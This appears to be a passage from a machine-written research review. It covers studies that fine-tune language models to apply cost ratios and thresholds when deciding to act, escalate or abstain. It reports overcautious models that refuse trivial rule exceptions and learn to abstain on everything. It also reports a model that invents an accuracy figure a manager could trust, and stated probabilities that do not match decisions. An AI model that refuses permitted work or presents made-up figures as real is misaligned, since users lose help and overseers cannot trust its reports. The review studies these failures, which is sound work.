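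The training prompts covered three datasets, four ways of describing the costs, and cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50. The test added a fourth dataset, MovieLens, which was held out of training, and used 300 prompts per dataset, 50 at each ratio. The researchers report scores for three of the four cost descriptions, which they call Original, Dollar and Wording. Eleven of the 12 scores are 100%, including all three for MovieLens. The other is 98.3%, for hotel bookings with the Dollar description.

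DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju attribute the lower score to a single error in a case where R(1 − p) is exactly 1. But one error in 300 would give 99.7%. A score of 98.3% means five errors in 300 or one in 60.

The test may have repeated the same calculations. The overconfidence analysis has 304 pairings across 31 model-dataset combinations, or about ten signals per dataset. If the fine-tuning test used the same signals, ten signals and six ratios would make 60 different calculations, so each would appear about five times in 300 prompts. A model that always got one calculation wrong and the rest right would then score 98.3%.

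An error at an exact tie is harmless. Repeated cases would matter more, because the MovieLens score would then be based on about 60 different calculations. A model that gets 300 independent cases right probably has an error rate below 1%, but if it has got only 60 right, with no errors, the rate could still be as high as 5%.

### How new is the new domain?

The researchers say the trained policy generalises across datasets, cost ratios, prompt framings and held-out domains, but MovieLens is the only part of the test they describe as held out. The test repeats the training ratios, and the three reported cost descriptions appear to be among the four used in training. The high scores show that one model can learn all these variants together, but not that it can handle a new ratio or description.

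The MovieLens result does test a new domain. In one example, a user has given Toy Story four stars and Braveheart five, and the model must predict whether they will prefer The Shawshank Redemption or Twelve Monkeys. If the signal gives an accuracy of 70%, the calculation is the same as for a loan application with p = 0.70.

To get these cases right, the model has to find the accuracy in a sentence about films, multiply and compare. This is still a form of transfer, because fine-tuning could have tied the calculation to words such as "applicant" or "booking", and the result suggests that it didn't. The model must also pick the right number from several. In the loan example, it has to ignore another percentage, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 14.3%. The film example is easier in this respect because its other numbers are star ratings and counts, so the signal would contain the only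 percentage.

The decision tree has already used data from the new domain to estimate how reliable the model's predictions are, so the model does not have to judge this itself. In an unfamiliar subject, that judgment is often the hard part of deciding whether to escalate. A company that wanted to use the trained model for insurance claims would first need records of past claims to calculate the accuracies. It could then compare each accuracy with the threshold in a line of code.

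A harder test would word the accuracy differently, such as "three wrong predictions in every ten", or spread the evidence over several sentences. Training would be more useful there, because simple code couldn't find the numbers. MoralMachine could also have been a second held-out domain, but the researchers report results on it only for models they had not fine-tuned.

They also call chain-of-thought supervision critical to the result, but they don't report fine-tuning a model on the decisions alone, so it's unclear whether such a model would do as well on films. It would also be useful to test the original Qwen3.5-9B with the formula in its prompt. Its best reported score, 78.8%, comes from a prompt that gave the cost but no instructions for using it, so fine-tuning may have helped mainly by supplying the method.

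### Removing the accuracy

When the researchers deleted the signal, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy and still chose the right action 84.7% of the time on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans.

The table shows which action the invented accuracies lead to at each ratio, and when that action is wrong.

| Cost ratio (threshold) | Action at an invented accuracy of 75% to 85% | Wrong when the true accuracy is |
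|---|---|---|
| 2 (50%) | Act | Below 50% |
| 4 (75%) | Act (a tie at exactly 75%) | Below 75% |
| 8 (87.5%) | Escalate | Above 87.5% |
| 10 (90%) | Escalate | Above 90% |
| 20 (95%) | Escalate | Above 95% |
| 50 (98%) | Escalate | Above 98% |

Without the signal, the model in effect decided by the ratio alone, acting at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalating at the rest. So a model that has no information about the chance of error can score about 84% on this test. The fine-tuned model's perfect scores are well above that, but a weaker model could score 85% or 90% and seem to have nearly learned the rule.

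The model also made errors at ratios other than R = 4. If each ratio had the same number of prompts, the average score over the other five must have been between about 87% and 92%. These errors were most likely at R = 8 and R = 10, where the model would have escalated cases with an accuracy of, say, 91%.

The scores at R = 4 also help to interpret the earlier prompting results. Without the signal, the fine-tuned model acted in nearly every case at this ratio and scored 48% to 68%. The original Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.0% at the same ratio before the researchers stated any costs. That score also covers comments and films, so the two are not directly comparable, but 62.0% may be little better than the score for acting every time.

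The drop from 100% to 84% confirms that the model uses the signal when there is one. It would have been more informative to change the number, for example from 91% to 60%, and check whether the decision changed, because this would keep the prompt in the form the model saw in training. The researchers also did not remove the signal from the film prompts, so it is unclear what the model does in a new domain when it isn't told how accurate it is.

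The model's invented accuracies could mislead a manager who reads its response. Its arithmetic was correct throughout, so the manager would see a plausible accuracy and a sound calculation, with no sign that the model had made up the accuracy. Training on some prompts without a signal, with target responses that note the missing accuracy and escalate, might prevent this.

### Learning from people's reasons

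Many workplace decisions have no stated accuracy or cost ratio. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether fine-tuning transfers between such decisions. They wrote ten scenarios in which someone must decide whether to break a rule. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake has asked you to buy flour for no more than $10. The cheapest flour costs more than that by one of six amounts, from one cent to $15. Others involve a loan applicant whose credit score is below the bank's minimum and a pizza customer who lives outside the delivery area.

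The researchers asked 303 people in the United States for decisions and reasons. When the flour cost $10.01, a cent over budget, 92.3% chose to buy it. The 13 models tested were much stricter and often refused even the smallest exceptions. Asking GPT-4o to weigh the consequences didn't help with the flour, because its reasoning was that overspending by a cent could upset the friend.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a separate model for each scenario. They trained some models on people's yes-or-no answers alone, and others on both the answers and the reasons. To measure success, they took the difference between the model's refusal rate and the human rate at each level of each scenario, then averaged the differences. The table gives these averages in percentage points, so lower is better.

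| Training | Tested on | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All scenarios | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Answers only | The training scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers and reasons | The training scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers and reasons | The other nine scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training on reasons in one scenario brought both models closer to people's decisions in the other nine. This transfer is harder than the one from loans to films because the prompts contain no formula or accuracy that the model can reuse, and the result is much less exact. The models were also learning a different target, human judgement, and people's refusal rates don't necessarily minimise anyone's costs.

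It is less clear whether the reasons help. In the first version of their paper, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues reported fine-tuning only for GPT-4o. They found that training carried over to new scenarios only when it included reasons, and concluded that explanations were critical. They repeat this conclusion in the abstract of the April 2026 version, although Gemini did slightly better when trained on answers alone.

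GPT-4o and Gemini both trained on 303 answers per scenario, but only Gemini came close to people's decisions. The number of answers therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two models, although DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that training on more answers can make up for leaving out the reasons.

OpenAI's system rejected many of the GPT-4o training sets, so the researchers could train it on plain answers in only four scenarios and on reasons in only five. They also used just 50 examples with reasons, to lower the risk of rejection. GPT-4o did better with reasons despite having fewer examples, so the reasons probably helped, but the two averages cover different sets of scenarios.

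In this training, the reasons also come after the answer, unlike in chain-of-thought fine-tuning. The target for the flour might be "Yes", followed by a remark that one cent is trivial. Because the model answers before it gives a reason, the reasons can only help by changing what the model learns during training.

Another odd result is that the Gemini models did better on new scenarios than on the ones they had trained on. The way the researchers averaged the results might explain this. Nine models answered each new scenario, and if the researchers averaged the models' refusal rates before comparing them with people's, errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out. For example, suppose people refuse 50% of the time, one model refuses 20% of the time and another 80%. Each model is 30 percentage points from the human rate, but their average matches it exactly.

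Some of the improvement may also come from random variation in the models' answers. The researchers ran most of the original models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time, and the fine-tuned models at the default temperature, which allows more variation. If 40% of people refuse a request, a model that always grants it agrees with the majority but is 40 points from the human refusal rate, while a model that refuses at random 40% of the time matches that rate. The fine-tuned models were still more lenient than the originals when run at zero, so the temperature setting can't explain the whole change.

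A model could also move closer to the human rates on new scenarios by refusing less often, whatever the request. To test this, the researchers put the models' refusal rates for the six levels in all 720 possible orders and compared each order with people's rates. If a model refused equally often at every level, every order would match equally well. But for both GPT-4o and Gemini, the correct order matched people's decisions better than nearly all the others. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned to take some account of how serious each exception was, even in scenarios they had not trained on.

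## Does a trained rule survive payoff descriptions it has never seen?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model chose correctly on films, a subject absent from its training, but the test apparently used cost descriptions familiar from training. Yamin and colleagues changed both the subject and the payoff descriptions, and their models had to estimate the probability themselves instead of reading it in the prompt. After direct fine-tuning, the models applied the costs about as well in new domains as in familiar ones, but they made many more mistakes when the payoffs took a form not used in training.

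The study uses six small models, three from the Gemma 4 family (E2B, E4B and 12B) and three from the Qwen3.5 family (2B, 4B and 9B). The training cases come from fifteen domains, including loan risk, student dropout and machine failure. Five more domains appear only in the test: wildfires, gamma-ray signals, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. Each case is a row from a public dataset, rewritten as prose, and involves an event that either happens or doesn't.

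Before training, each model estimates the probability five times from the evidence alone, and the average of these estimates is its reference belief. The training target for a decision prompt consists of this belief and the action with the lower expected loss under it.

Suppose a model's answers about a student average 0.30. At the threshold of 1/11 from the earlier dropout example, the training target is a probability of 0.30 and the decision to intervene. If the costs are reversed, the threshold becomes 10/11, and the target keeps the probability of 0.30 but changes the decision to holding back. This trains the model to keep its estimate when payoffs appear and to act on it, but gives it no feedback on whether 0.30 was a good estimate.

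Each training run left out two of the eight framings, either both from one of the four classes or one each from two classes. The researchers used eight such pairs with direct and chain-of-thought versions of two tasks, making 32 training runs per model and 192 in all.

### One threshold in four payoff classes

The researchers' example prompts use a threshold of 1/6, where a false positive costs 100 and a false negative costs 500. The table shows one framing from each class for a model that assigns the event a probability of 0.30. The active option is the one that has the better outcome if the event occurs.

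| Class | Example | Active option at p = 0.30 | Passive option at p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600 | Intervene: lose 100 | Hold: lose 0.30 × 600 = 180 |
| Hedge or offset | Stake 100 to win 500 | Bet: gain 0.30 × 500 − 0.70 × 100 = 80 | Decline: 0 |
| Sure or contingent payment | Take 100 for certain, or 600 if the event occurs | Contingent fee: gain 0.30 × 600 = 180 | Flat fee: gain 100 |
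| Ratio only | A miss costs five times as much as a false alarm | Act: cost 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | Hold: cost 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 |

The active option is better by 80 in every row where the prompt gives amounts. In the last row, it is better by 0.80 of a false alarm, which is also 80 if a false alarm costs 100. At probability p, the advantage is 600p − 100, so it is zero at p = 1/6 in all four classes.

The other framings in these classes are buying insurance, buying a financial contract, holding out for a better price on an asset, and comparing the rewards for two kinds of correct decision.

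A habit of playing safe would cause opposite mistakes in different rows. Intervening is the safe choice because it costs 100 for certain, while holding risks a loss of 600. The flat fee is the safe choice because the contingent fee may pay nothing. At p = 0.30, a model that always plays safe will correctly intervene but wrongly take the flat fee. At p = 0.10, holding loses only 60 on average and the contingent fee pays 60 on average, so the same model will wrongly intervene but correctly take the flat fee.

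A subtler shortcut, choosing the option with the fixed 100 whenever the event looks likely, could cause more errors. A model using it would do well in the protective and betting framings, where it gives up 100 to act and should do so when the event is likely enough. In the flat-fee framing, the model receives the 100 for not taking the risk, so it should choose the fixed amount when the event is too unlikely to justify the risk. The shortcut would therefore give the wrong answer at every probability except an exact tie.

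Untrained models sometimes treat bets differently from equivalent decisions described in other ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) posed equivalent decisions in three ways: as a probability threshold to apply, a pair of error costs, and a bet. They inferred a model's belief about each case from its answers to 16 prompts, then estimated how high the belief had to be before the model acted. Less capable models often needed a higher belief to place a bet than to take the equivalent action under another description. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models.

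Smolin and Wilder don't call the reluctance to bet irrational, because it could be ordinary risk aversion. Risk aversion could also explain some of the untrained models' errors in the study by Yamin and colleagues. In the prompts that ask for an answer without reasoning, only the two ratio framings include an instruction to minimise expected cost or maximise expected reward. The other six give no objective, but a cautious choice still counts as a mistake. Fine-tuning may therefore help partly by teaching the model which objective the test uses.

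### Separating a shifted belief from a misused cost

One of the two measures Yamin and colleagues use is belief-conditional decision error, the share of decisions that contradict the probability the model reports alongside them. If the threshold is 1/6 and the model reports 0.30 but holds, the decision counts as an error.

Belief distortion is the average absolute gap between the probability the model reports with its decision and its reference belief. If the reference belief is 0.30 but the model reports 0.10 after seeing the payoffs and then holds, the distortion is 0.20 and there is no decision error. GPT-5.5 showed distortion without decision error in the code-review experiment.

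Some gap would appear even if the payoffs had no effect, because a model's answers vary between runs. The researchers estimate the size of this gap, which they call the sampling-noise floor. Let σ_C be the spread of the probabilities a model reports when it answers the same decision prompt repeatedly, and σ_A the spread of its answers to the evidence-only question. An average of five answers has a spread of σ_A/√5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected gap is

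√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

If both spreads are 0.10, the floor is about 0.087. A measured gap of 0.20 would then mean an excess distortion of about 0.11, and the study reports this excess. The normal approximation is rough for direct answers because about half of the repeated pairs are identical.

Decision error also depends on whether the model bases its choice on the probability it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this without assuming how bad the model considers each kind of error. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of illness but diagnoses only some of them as ill. If those patients really are ill more often than the others, the model's decisions reflect information missing from its stated probability. The test detected such information in models' medical decisions, but only a little in the strongest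 models.

Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities measure belief better in stronger models. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the available responses. For weak models, it did much worse. So when a small model seems to misuse costs, the problem may sometimes be that its stated probability doesn't match the belief behind its decision.

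### New domains and new payoffs cause different errors

Without training or written reasoning, the six models contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Larger models were hardly better. The six models' stated probabilities also shifted when payoffs appeared, with an excess distortion of 0.16 to 0.24. Direct fine-tuning reduced both problems for every model, but new material had opposite effects on the two measures.

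| What is new in the test | Decision error after direct fine-tuning | Excess belief distortion after direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Within 0.03 of the error on familiar domains for five models, and lower for the sixth | Two to three times as high as on familiar domains |
| Whole payoff class | 0.16 to 0.43, higher than on familiar framings for every model | At most 0.02 higher than on familiar framings |

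An error of 0.43 is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. Every model did better on a new framing when its training included the other framing in the same class, though still worse than on framings it had been trained on. For example, training on bets presumably helps a model interpret a financial contract whose buyer either loses the price paid or makes a profit.

Excess distortion after direct fine-tuning was two to three times as large in new domains, but this is a fairly small problem because it stayed between 0.02 and 0.12 in every part of the test, below the untrained models' range. Still, the increase leaves it unclear whether the models learned to disregard the payoffs. In training, a model sees its own earlier estimates for many students, so it could learn to reproduce similar numbers for similar records. It has no such examples for wildfires, so there it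 has to disregard the payoffs to keep its estimate steady.

Training a second model on the same evidence and target probabilities, but without any payoffs, could measure how much of the improvement comes from reproducing familiar estimates. If the second model's probability estimates for student records were just as stable when payoffs were added, the first model's stability on those records wouldn't show that it had learned to ignore payoffs.

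Models generally used the costs better after chain-of-thought fine-tuning. On familiar framings, Gemma 12B and the 4B and 9B Qwen models made errors in fewer than 2% of decisions. Chain-of-thought fine-tuning beat direct fine-tuning in all but one comparison across the six models and the parts of the test.

Chain-of-thought fine-tuning made Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B worse on whole payoff classes that training had left out. Before fine-tuning, these models already had errors of only 0.05 to 0.08 when they reasoned in writing, using a prompt that explains how to compare expected values. The training seems to have made this general method less reliable on unfamiliar payoffs, even as it improved performance on familiar ones.

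For the three smallest models other than Qwen 4B, the case for training is stronger on familiar material. Smaller models made errors on 15% to 50% of items when they reasoned without training, and chain-of-thought fine-tuning cut this several-fold. The researchers also tried a prompt with two worked examples, one about paying a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss and one about choosing between a sure payment and an uncertain one. They call the guidance framing-neutral, but the examples closely resemble two of the four payoff classes. On those two classes, an untrained model with this prompt has therefore seen a similar problem, while a fine-tuned model may not have.

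Direct fine-tuning kept beliefs steadier than chain-of-thought fine-tuning did in the Qwen models, but the reverse tended to be true for Gemma. For Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B, asking the untrained model to reason preserved its beliefs about as well as chain-of-thought fine-tuning did.

### Why rewording is easier than a new payoff

Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to how an instruction is worded, even when training uses only one wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction in each run. Training reduced the variation in performance across paraphrases of the instruction by about 54% to 71% in the 1.7B and 4B models, but there was no statistically clear change in the 8B model.

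A model could do well on those paraphrases without reading them, because they all ask for the same judgement with the same two labels. When the instruction changes the answer, the model has to read it to do well. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using only the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models with prompts that assigned a number to each direction. During training, success on these prompts usually rose briefly and then fell to almost zero.

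To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the answers as if the old commands still applied. Scored this way, the models' success closely tracked their performance on ordinary prompts. They had learned to solve the puzzle but also to ignore the list of commands, because it never changed during training. When the researchers used four random words for the directions in each training example and defined them in the prompt, the models did much better with unfamiliar commands.

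Payoff descriptions are more like the Sokoban commands than Choi's paraphrases, because a model has to interpret them to choose correctly. Yamin and colleagues trained their models on six framings, so the models couldn't rely on a single description. But when the sure-or-contingent class was left out, the training included no choice between a certain payment and waiting for an uncertain one. The models could learn how such a choice works from either framing in that class, which may be why related framings helped.

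In the Sokoban study and an accompanying arithmetic game, combining varied prompts with chain-of-thought examples worked well on both new instructions and harder problems. In the payoff study, the same combination still made three models worse on new classes. Six framings may be too few, or the missing class may differ too much from the others. Every run trained on six framings, so the study can't show whether more classes would solve the problem. Training on one, two and three classes and testing on the same fourth class would help answer this.

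### Recognising that a cost is missing

A cost rule also needs both the cost of a false positive and the cost of a false negative. In a second task, half of the prompts leave out at least one of these costs, and the model must identify which, if any, are missing. If neither is missing, it must also choose an action. Otherwise, it should report its probability and decline to choose.

One prompt describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. In this scenario, failing to intervene before a dropout leaves the decision-maker 1,000 worse off, and an intervention takes about 45 minutes. The prompt doesn't include the loss from an unnecessary intervention, so the model can't calculate the threshold.

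The sentence about the 45 minutes replaces one of about the same length that would have stated the cost. If the researchers had deleted the cost sentence instead, the model could have learned that short prompts lack information. The replacement sentences also contain numbers, such as a 12-month policy term or a four-form case file, so the model can't identify prompts with missing information by counting numbers either.

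Even a short irrelevant sentence can affect such judgements. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed models two patient records and asked which had enough information to place the patient above or below a clinical score's cutoff. One score gives one point each for heart failure and for being at least 75, and classes a patient as high risk at two points or more. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the missing items can't change the result.

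The researchers then added irrelevant text averaging about eight tokens (words or parts of words) to one of the records. The table gives the error rates for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models in the fine-tuning study.

| Irrelevant text added to | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| The record with enough information | 61.7% | 19.2% |
| The record without enough information | 27.5% | 21.7% |

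Without reasoning, the model tended to avoid the record with the extra text. This raised its error rate when the text was in the correct record and lowered it when it was in the other. A test of missing information that also changed prompt length could therefore raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the costs. Watanabe and colleagues also found that adding a relevant fact to a record made models more likely to choose it, even when the fact didn't settle the classification. Reasoning substantially reduced the effect of irrelevant text, but models still favored records with added relevant facts.

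In the missing-cost test, untrained models that answered directly identified the right condition in 11% to 43% of cases. A model that assumed every prompt was complete would have been right half the time, so these models were not simply doing that. The one that scored 11% must have misjudged at least 78% of the complete prompts.

Direct fine-tuning raised the score for detecting missing costs to 85% for Gemma E2B and at least 93% for the other five models. Chain-of-thought fine-tuning never did better on this task, but the chain-of-thought version trained only on complete prompts was usually better at choosing an action. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two fine-tuned versions of each model in a routed system. The directly trained version checks for missing costs and, if it finds none, passes the case to the chain-of-thought version for a decision.

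| System | Identifies what is missing | Decision error on complete prompts | Condition and any decision both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% | 78% to 94% |
| Chain-of-thought fine-tuning on this task | 59% to 93% | 9% to 50% | Lower than direct fine-tuning for every model |
| Routed system | Same as direct fine-tuning | 2% to 18% on the cases it passes on | 88% to 99% for five of the six models |

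For the sixth model, Gemma E2B, the routed system came within two percentage points of direct fine-tuning. Both systems use the same check for missing costs, so the routed system's advantage on the other models comes entirely from better decisions on complete prompts.

The final column also counts correct responses to prompts that require no decision. Suppose the check is right 95% of the time on both kinds of prompt, and the second model makes the wrong decision in 10% of the complete cases it receives. The system is then right on 95% of the incomplete prompts and 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the complete ones, for an overall score of about 90%. A company whose prompts nearly always state both costs should expect a score closer to 85.5%.

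The wording may also explain part of the high recognition scores. In every framing, a sentence that states a cost says that one option "leaves you" some amount "worse off" than the other, and the irrelevant replacements never use this phrase. A model can therefore detect a missing cost by checking for the phrase, without understanding what the decision requires. Matching the length of the sentences doesn't remove this cue. A test could remove it by stating some costs in other words, such as "an unnecessary visit wastes $100", and using "worse off" in some irrelevant sentences.

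Declining to decide because a cost is missing is also sometimes stricter than good judgement requires. Suppose the model gives the student with no passed courses a 90% chance of dropping out. Holding back has an expected cost of 900, so intervening is better unless an unnecessary intervention costs more than 9,000. Forty-five minutes of an adviser's time is unlikely to cost that much. Under the standard that Watanabe and colleagues use, a missing fact matters if it could change the decision, and here a reasonable guess at the cost is enough to decide.

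### Coherent decisions can still be bad ones

A model can get a perfect score on both main measures and still give bad advice. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease, but the model estimates 5% both before and after it is given the payoffs. If a false positive costs 100 and a missed illness costs 1,000, the threshold for acting is about 9%, so not acting is consistent with the model's estimate. At the true 30% risk, however, not acting has an expected cost of 300, compared with 70 for acting. Training can't correct this error because the targets use the model's own estimates, not patients' outcomes. Anyone using such a model still needs to check its probabilities against real cases.

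The main task also offers only two actions. Adding the option to escalate would usually create two thresholds, as in the earlier diagnosis example. A model that has learned to compare two fixed options might not be able to choose among three.

All six models are small, and Smolin and Wilder found much weaker framing effects in highly capable models. In the earlier study of medical diagnoses by Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was the most likely of four systems to come close to the costs stated in the prompt. Larger models' performance might therefore drop less on a new payoff class, but they might also gain less from fine-tuning if they can already work out the costs.

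The study doesn't describe any cost pair as held out, so the models may have succeeded in new domains by using memorised thresholds. Memorising is easier because the fixed amount is always 100 in the six framings with money. For example, a threshold of 1/6 always appears with 600 in the intervention framing and 500 in the betting framing.

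## Does a trained rule extend to cost ratios it has never seen?

The fine-tuning studies by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju and by Yamin and colleagues don't report tests on new cost ratios. The closest evidence comes from experiments that trained models to abstain under different penalties or confidence thresholds. Most of these models responded weakly or erratically to the stated penalty or threshold, and the most consistent one followed it only when the wording was familiar.

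### Why one penalty isn't enough

Suppose training gives a model 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 point for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. The best confidence threshold for answering is then 0.5, whatever costs the prompt states.

If the prompt states a cost ratio of 10, the model should answer only when p is above 0.9. At p = 0.7, a model that follows the prompt abstains and earns nothing, but it would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average if it ignored the prompt and answered. Training with these rewards would teach the model to ignore the stated ratio.

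Any fixed set of rewards has the same limitation. If a right answer earns a, abstaining earns b and a wrong answer earns c, the threshold is (b − c)/(a − c).

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold | Equivalent cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.65 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | 0.91 | 11 |

The first row is the usual reward for training on problems with checkable answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that the training method TruthRL uses a fixed reward much like the one in the second row. The third row is the most cautious setting that Jha and colleagues (2026) tried. Changing the fixed reward makes the model bolder or more cautious, but training encourages it to use a ratio stated in the prompt only if the reward changes with that ratio.

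### One model for each penalty, or one for all

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their method, reinforced hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different λ, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 validation problems, each attempted 16 times.

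| Training penalty (threshold) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0) | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 (0.50) | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 (0.67) | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 (0.83) | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 (0.91) | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The extra abstentions look sensible. The model trained at a penalty of 10 had about 26 percentage points fewer right answers and about 9 points fewer wrong ones than the model trained without a penalty. If the two models are equally good at maths, about 75% of the extra answers the penalised model withheld would have been right, which is below its 91% threshold for answering.

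Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a single model for all five penalties. For each problem, they drew a penalty at random, stated it in the prompt and used it in the reward. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

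If a model ignores the stated penalty, training with varying penalties is equivalent to training with their average. Such a model can still do quite well. In the same experiment, the copy trained at a penalty of 2 would average 0.654 points per problem across the five penalties, while using the best copy for each penalty would average 0.685. Taking the stated penalty into account would therefore add only about 0.03 points per problem, which is a weak incentive to learn to do it. The stated penalty would matter more if the training set had more problems near the thresholds.

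The 8-point response was also to penalties the model had seen in training, so it gives little reason to expect success with new ones. Separate models avoid this weakness, but a company would need to train one for each new ratio, and training can fail when the ratio is high. On a set of logic puzzles, the copy trained at a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle and so earned 0 points, while the copy trained at a penalty of 10 earned 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20.

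### Drawing a new threshold for every question

Five penalties may be too few for a model to learn a general rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew a new threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. With so many values, a model can't store a separate threshold for each one.

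Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Its rates of refusal and error barely changed with the stated threshold. It refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should always answer, and it still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 1. They describe these experiments as preliminary and suggest that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

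The size of the penalties may also have contributed. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999, so a few very strict prompts could outweigh many lenient ones and teach the model to refuse in general. This would fit the refusals at a threshold of 0. But the training algorithm compares answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards, which probably weakens the effect.

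### Training on two thresholds, then four

Moon instead used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo 3 7B Instruct on 2,276 questions from TriviaQA. The model first answered every question without the option to abstain. In a new conversation, Moon asked it whether each answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon then compared these probabilities with the graded answers to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

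Each question appeared in training four times: without a scoring rule, with an instruction never to abstain, with a threshold of 0.5 and with a threshold of 0.9. In the first two versions, the target was always an answer. In the other two, it was an answer if the estimated chance of being right was above the threshold and "I don't know" if it wasn't. Answers made up 56% of the targets at 0.5 but only 3.3% at 0.9.

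Moon trained three copies with different random seeds and tested them on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, at the two training thresholds and at held-out thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.75. After seeing the results, Moon trained one more copy at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows coverage, the share of questions a model answers. An asterisk marks held-out thresholds. The last column shows the coverage from applying the rule behind the training targets directly to the estimated probabilities.

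| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds | Rule applied in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.9%* | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| 0.4 | Not tested | 53.7%* | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 27.2% | 36.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.9%* | 18.9%* | 26.6% |
| 0.7 | Not tested | 6.8% | 18.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.1%* | 4.7%* | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | Not tested | 1.6%* | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The models trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although the lower threshold calls for more answers. At 0.6 they behaved almost as they had learned to at 0.9. On new questions at the two training thresholds, they roughly reproduced the decisions they had learned, so the main problem seems to be the thresholds in between. Moon suggests that two training values, one of which nearly always calls for abstaining, gave the models too little to interpolate from.

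Moon had defined a test of threshold-following in advance, with three conditions for each held-out threshold. Coverage had to lie between the coverage at the neighbouring thresholds. The model's decisions had to agree better with the rule for the stated threshold than with the rule for the nearest training threshold. The model could score at most 0.02 points per question below always abstaining.

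The models trained at two thresholds passed at 0.6 but failed at 0.3 and 0.75. The pass at 0.6 is weak evidence that the rule transferred, because a very cautious model can meet the second condition without using the threshold. The models' agreement with the rule for 0.6 was 9 percentage points higher than with the rule for 0.5. A model that abstained on every question would show a gap of about 10 points, because the rule for 0.6 calls for more abstentions.

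Training at four thresholds worked much better. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.9, and the model declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one in only 0.1% of cases, down from 14.6%. At the held-out thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, it also scored higher than always abstaining would. However, Moon also used 50% more training examples for this model and trained it with only one seed, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

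This model still failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run. It met the coverage condition at all four held-out thresholds and the score condition at all but 0.75, but its decisions did not agree best with the rule for the stated threshold at any of the four. This failure may reflect too much caution more than poor interpolation. At 0.6 the model answered 18.9% of the questions, close to the 18.2% that the rule allows at 0.7. It was also too cautious at training thresholds of 0.5 and above, so its errors at 0.6 and 0.75 aren't specific to thresholds it hadn't seen. Moon describes the agreement condition as a check against the training rule, not a requirement for following a threshold.

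None of this tests high cost ratios well. The training thresholds run from 0.3 to 0.9, which correspond to cost ratios of about 1.4 to 10. Moon also tried 0.95, a ratio of 20, but at that threshold the rule allows an answer to only 0.7% of the questions. A model that treated 0.95 as 0.9 would make almost the same decisions.

### Abstention that depends on one sentence

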